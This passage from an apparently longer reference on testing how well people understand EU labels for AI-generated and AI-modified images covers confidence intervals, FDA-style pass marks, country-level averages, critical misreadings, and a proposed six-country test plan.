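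centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 43 correct answers from 50 people, the centre is 83.4% and the half-width is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 74% to 93%. For 180 correct answers from 200 people (90%), the interval runs from about 85% to 93%.

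FDA advises manufacturers to count a test as a success only if the lower end of the interval is above the target. Under this rule, 43 correct answers out of 50 (86%) would not meet a target of 85%. The table shows which scores would pass, and how often a good mark would fail by chance. The last column gives the largest number of critical confusions a test can have and still rule out a true rate of 5% or more, with one-sided 95% confidence.

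| People tested | Correct answers needed | Chance that a mark understood by 90% of the population passes | Critical confusions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 (96%) | 11% | Too few people to tell |
| 100 | 92 (92%) | 32% | 1 |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 56% | 4 |
| 400 | 354 (88.5%) | 86% | 12 |

A test with 50 people per country, the minimum in recent editions of ISO's method, would reject most marks that nine in ten people understand. The FDA recommends samples large enough to keep the risk of failing a good label between 10% and 20%. Of the sample sizes in the table, only 400 meets this recommendation.

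Small tests are also poor at ruling out rare mistakes. If none of 50 people critically confuses a mark, the true rate of critical confusion could still be nearly 6%, because at that rate all 50 would avoid the mistake about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 people with no critical confusions. They need 149 to rule out 2% and 299 to rule out 1%.

*Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines* shows how much this affects real results. With a readable medicine label around the icons, the judges found no critical confusions for any of the five designs. But 150 people had seen the "Ac" icon and only 55 had seen "Ace", so the result rules out a critical confusion rate above about 2% for "Ac" and above about 5.3% for "Ace".

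FDA applied its own rule to a model label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It tested the label on 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. According to RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation, the target was 85% for most steps in the directions but 90% for "Call 911 immediately", which FDA considered especially important. In its review, FDA reports that 641 people (90.3%) understood this step, but it missed its target because the lower end of the confidence interval was 87.9%. The label met six of its eight targets, and FDA still judged it adequate overall. A regulator that sets a pass mark in advance can still make exceptions, but it has to explain them.

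An interval accounts only for chance, not for a sample that leaves out older people or for a lenient judge. A pass also does not show that people will act on what they understood. ISO warned in 2001 that its method does not ensure that people comply with a sign. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that often more than 90% of people understand a single statement on a medicine label, but that fewer may choose and use the medicine correctly, because that requires combining several statements.

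### How an average can hide a country that fails

Suppose testers show a mark to 200 people in each of five countries. In each of four countries, 192 people (96%) understand it, but in the fifth only 110 (55%) do. Overall, 878 of 1,000 people (87.8%) understand the mark, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 90%. The mark therefore passes if the pass mark is 85%, even though nearly half of the people tested in the fifth country did not understand it. Testing more people in all five countries would narrow the interval and make the pass look more certain, without revealing this problem.

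Weighting the results by population would make poor results in small countries even harder to see. Slovenia has about 2 million of the EU's 450 million people. If nobody there understood a mark that 88% of people in the rest of the EU understood, the EU average would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Averages can also hide differences between groups within a country. In the acetaminophen study, nearly nine in ten people picked the right active ingredient from a list. People with limited health literacy, meaning difficulty understanding medical information, were the most likely to need the icon, but only 68.6% of them picked the right ingredient, compared with 91.8% of the others.

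The same can happen with messages. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a test of a contraceptive pill's label on 163 people. At least 95% understood each of 10 main messages, but only 89% understood the eleventh, that people who have had a blood clot should not take the pill. The review recommends giving more weight to the most critical messages instead of counting how many pass.

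Testers of AI marks therefore need to report results for each country separately. Sekwenz adds that errors in applying labels may also be more common in some languages and cultures than in others. The country where marks are least understood could also be the one where they are most often misapplied, and a comprehension test would reveal only the first problem.

### The cost of a mistake

The right pass mark depends on what happens to people who misread the symbol, and they can seldom correct the mistake by looking more closely at the picture. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of how well people recognise AI-made content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance.

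A calculation shows why a regulator needs to limit critical confusions as well as require understanding. Let *B* be the benefit to a viewer who reads the mark correctly and *H* the harm to one who critically confuses it, both compared with seeing no mark. If *c* is the share of viewers who read it correctly and *k* the share who critically confuse it, the average effect on a viewer is *cB* − *kH*, assuming the mark does not affect other viewers.

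A mark with 85% correct readings and 5% critical confusions does more good than one with 67% and 1% only if 0.18B is greater than 0.04H, which means that a confusion does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a correct reading does good. That is probably true of a virtual sofa, but it may not be true of a forged video of a candidate if the confused viewers take the mark as proof that the video is genuine.

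#### The case for 85% and 5%

The size of the audience is one argument for applying the American rule for safety symbols to AI marks. In the 2026 audit of four platforms, deepfakes on risky topics had a median of 160,000 views. If every view came from a different person who noticed the mark, lowering the pass mark from 85% to 67% could leave 28,800 more people uninformed about a single video. A mark that just met the 5% limit on critical confusion would still mislead 8,000 of the 160,000 viewers.

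The argument is stronger for elections, because a correction may come after people have voted. The Code also asks signatories to consider sensitive settings such as finance, medicine and education.

One argument for a lower pass mark is that engineers chose these figures for hazards that can kill or maim, and even they did not expect symbols for radiation or biohazards to reach 85%. A sign on a machine may also be a worker's only warning, whereas a platform can add a sentence or a link to a fact-check.

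But a strict pass mark would also do little harm, because publishers can add a sentence. If a symbol fails, disclosure is still compulsory, so the publisher would have to use words instead. The words would take up some space on the picture and need translating, which is a small drawback compared with leaving a hazard unmarked.

#### The case for a lower mark

Misreading an AI label on a picture of a living room does not injure anyone. Taking the label to mean "this is false" also seems to have limited effects. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label did not significantly change people's support for the policy in the article. People can learn what a symbol means, as the Polish nursing students did after one explanation. A regulator that required 85% of people to understand a symbol at first sight might reject one that almost everyone would understand within two years.

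This argument works better for furniture than for medicine. A viewer who misreads the mark on a video of an invented doctor could stop taking a drug she needs. Publishers may also leave out words, since the Code allows the plain "AI" icon on its own. And it is far from certain that viewers will learn what a mark means, as AdChoices shows. An expected improvement can justify adopting a mark for a trial period if somebody tests it again.

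#### The case for stricter limits on some misreadings

The 5% limit covers all critical confusions together, although some are much worse than others. It seems too high for the misreading "someone has checked this", which makes people trust a deepfake more.

It is harder to prove that a symbol meets a stricter limit, and meeting it may be impossible. When Altay and Gilardi asked people directly whether "AI-generated" meant that AI had checked the facts, roughly three in ten probably agreed at least a little. Redesigning a small icon is unlikely to reduce that figure to 2%.

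However, a direct question can suggest a misreading, so testers should apply the limit to answers people give in their own words. They should also show another group a plain sentence instead of the symbol. If these misreadings are as common in that group, the problem lies in what people believe about AI, and redrawing the symbol would not solve it.

### A plan for testing "generated" and "modified"

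This plan tests the icons "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED" together. Its numbers come from this reference's own reasoning and are not requirements of any law or standard.

#### Meanings

The testers first write down what each icon should and should not convey.

| | "AI + GENERATED" | "AI + MODIFIED" |
|---|---|---|
| Referent | AI made the whole picture | AI changed part of an existing picture |
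| Example | An apartment that does not exist | A real apartment with an AI-generated sofa |
| Fully correct answer | "A computer made this photo from nothing" | "They added something with AI" |
| Correct about AI, but not about how much it did | "AI was used" | "AI was used" |
| Excluded meanings | AI changed only a part; someone has checked the picture; the news is false | AI made everything; someone has checked the picture; the news is false |

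Each answer gets two scores. The first is for knowing that AI made or altered the picture, which is the message the law requires. The second is for knowing whether AI made all or only part of it.

#### People

The test takes place in six countries whose languages could affect how well people understand the letters "AI": Sweden ("AI"), Germany ("KI"), Spain ("IA"), Hungary ("MI"), Slovenia ("UI") and Greece, which has its own alphabet. In each country, 1,000 people are randomly split into five groups of 200. Two groups each see a different icon, two each see a different plain sentence in their own language, such as "AI changed this picture", and one sees no mark. That makes 6,000 people in total and 1,200 for each version.

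At least a quarter of each group should be over 60, and at least one in six should have difficulty reading. The FDA advises testing people's literacy directly, because years of schooling don't reliably indicate it. Blind people need separate sessions in which they use their own software.

Children also need a separate test. According to a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines, notices for content aimed at children must be in an official language of the country. The English word "MODIFIED" does not seem to meet this requirement in most of the EU, so the test should show children a translated version.

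#### Questions

People use their own phones, and nobody tells them that the study is about AI. The order of the steps keeps later questions from giving away the answers to earlier ones.

1. They scroll through an invented feed that includes a news post and an apartment listing, both with the same version of the mark. The mark has the size and position that a publisher would use.
2. The feed disappears, and they say whether anything in it described how the pictures had been made. This measures whether they noticed the mark.
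3. The listing reappears, and they answer "What do you think this mark means?" and "What, if anything, would happen if you tapped it?" in their own words.
4. They answer a question about a situation, such as "Marta wants to rent this apartment. Can she expect to find the sofa there?", and explain why. FDA recommends a follow-up of this kind, because people who guess get half of all yes-or-no questions right.
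5. They look at a picture without a mark and say whether they can tell how it was made.
6. They see both icons on new pictures and say what AI did in each case. The answers go into a confusion table.

The realistic feed is important because a symbol's surroundings can greatly change its score. In the acetaminophen study, 31% of people understood the "Ac" icon on a medicine label with blurred text, and 75% understood it when the text was readable.

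The testers write a list of acceptable answers in advance. In each language, three judges score the answers without knowing which version each person saw. An answer counts as a critical confusion if at least two of the three judges say it is one, the same rule as in the acetaminophen research.

#### Pass marks

An icon may appear without further explanation if it meets all of these conditions:

- **AI's involvement.** The lower end of the interval is above 85% for the six countries together, which takes 1,045 correct answers out of 1,200. It is also above 75% in every single country, which takes 163 out of 200.
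- **All or part.** For each icon, the lower end of the interval is above 75% when people see both icons.
- **Comparison with words.** The icon is no more than five percentage points less well understood than the plain sentence. Testers may accept a larger gap if many more people notice the icon.

Requiring the full 85% in every country would be too strict for groups of this size. An icon that 90% of people in each of the six countries understood would score at least 85% in all six only about 3% of the time. Lowering the minimum for each country to 75% avoids this problem, and would still fail an icon that only 55% of people in one country understood.

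If the lower end of the interval for the six countries together is between 67% and 85%, publishers may use the icon for a year, but only next to the plain sentence. Below 67%, they should use the sentence alone. The pass mark for telling the icons apart is 75%, lower than the main pass mark, because someone who mixes them up still learns that AI was involved.

#### Limits for each misreading

Each misreading has its own limit, and a symbol that exceeds any of them fails, however high its overall score. The third column gives the largest number of people out of 1,200 who can make the mistake while the testers can still rule out a true rate at the limit.

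| Misreading | Limit | Most people out of 1,200 | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has checked the picture, or it is genuine | 2% | 15 | A warning becomes a reason for trust |
| "GENERATED" means that AI changed only a part | 5% | 47 | A buyer may travel to see an apartment that does not exist |
| The news in the post is false | 5% | 47 | People may ignore something true and urgent |
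| "MODIFIED" means that AI made everything | 10% | 102 | The viewer is mostly too careful |
| A picture without a mark must be real | 5 points more than in the group that saw no marks | Not applicable | People may already believe this before they see any mark |
| The mark opens an AI tool, or no person was involved | No separate limit | Not applicable | These count as wrong answers, but leave the viewer no worse off than without a mark |

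Thinking that no person was involved is a mistake only for "MODIFIED", because "GENERATED" is meant for content without human editorial control. Each country also has its own limit on how many people may think "someone has checked the picture". The limit is 4 out of 200, which rules out a rate of 5% in that country.

Critical confusion rates of 1% or 2% for each of six marks could still add up to a worrying total, so the testers should also report how many people made at least one such confusion.

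#### Retest after a year

A year after publishers start using the icons, the testers repeat the whole test with new people in the same countries. The original participants have already thought about the icons, so their answers would no longer represent the public's. The testers also ask how often people have seen the icons, to check whether those who have seen them more understand them better.

Understanding could rise with practice, or fall if apps keep using "AI" as a button label. With 1,200 people in each test, a rise from 75% to 80% would clearly be greater than chance. With only 200 people tested in a single country, a change of less than about eight points could be chance, so following one country closely requires a larger group there.

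An icon on trial should be withdrawn if it still scores below 85% and has not improved. The Code already makes a task force responsible for updating the EU icons, so that group could act on the result. If only Hungary's score fell below its minimum, for example, the task force could keep the letters "AI" and recommend a Hungarian word in place of "MODIFIED".
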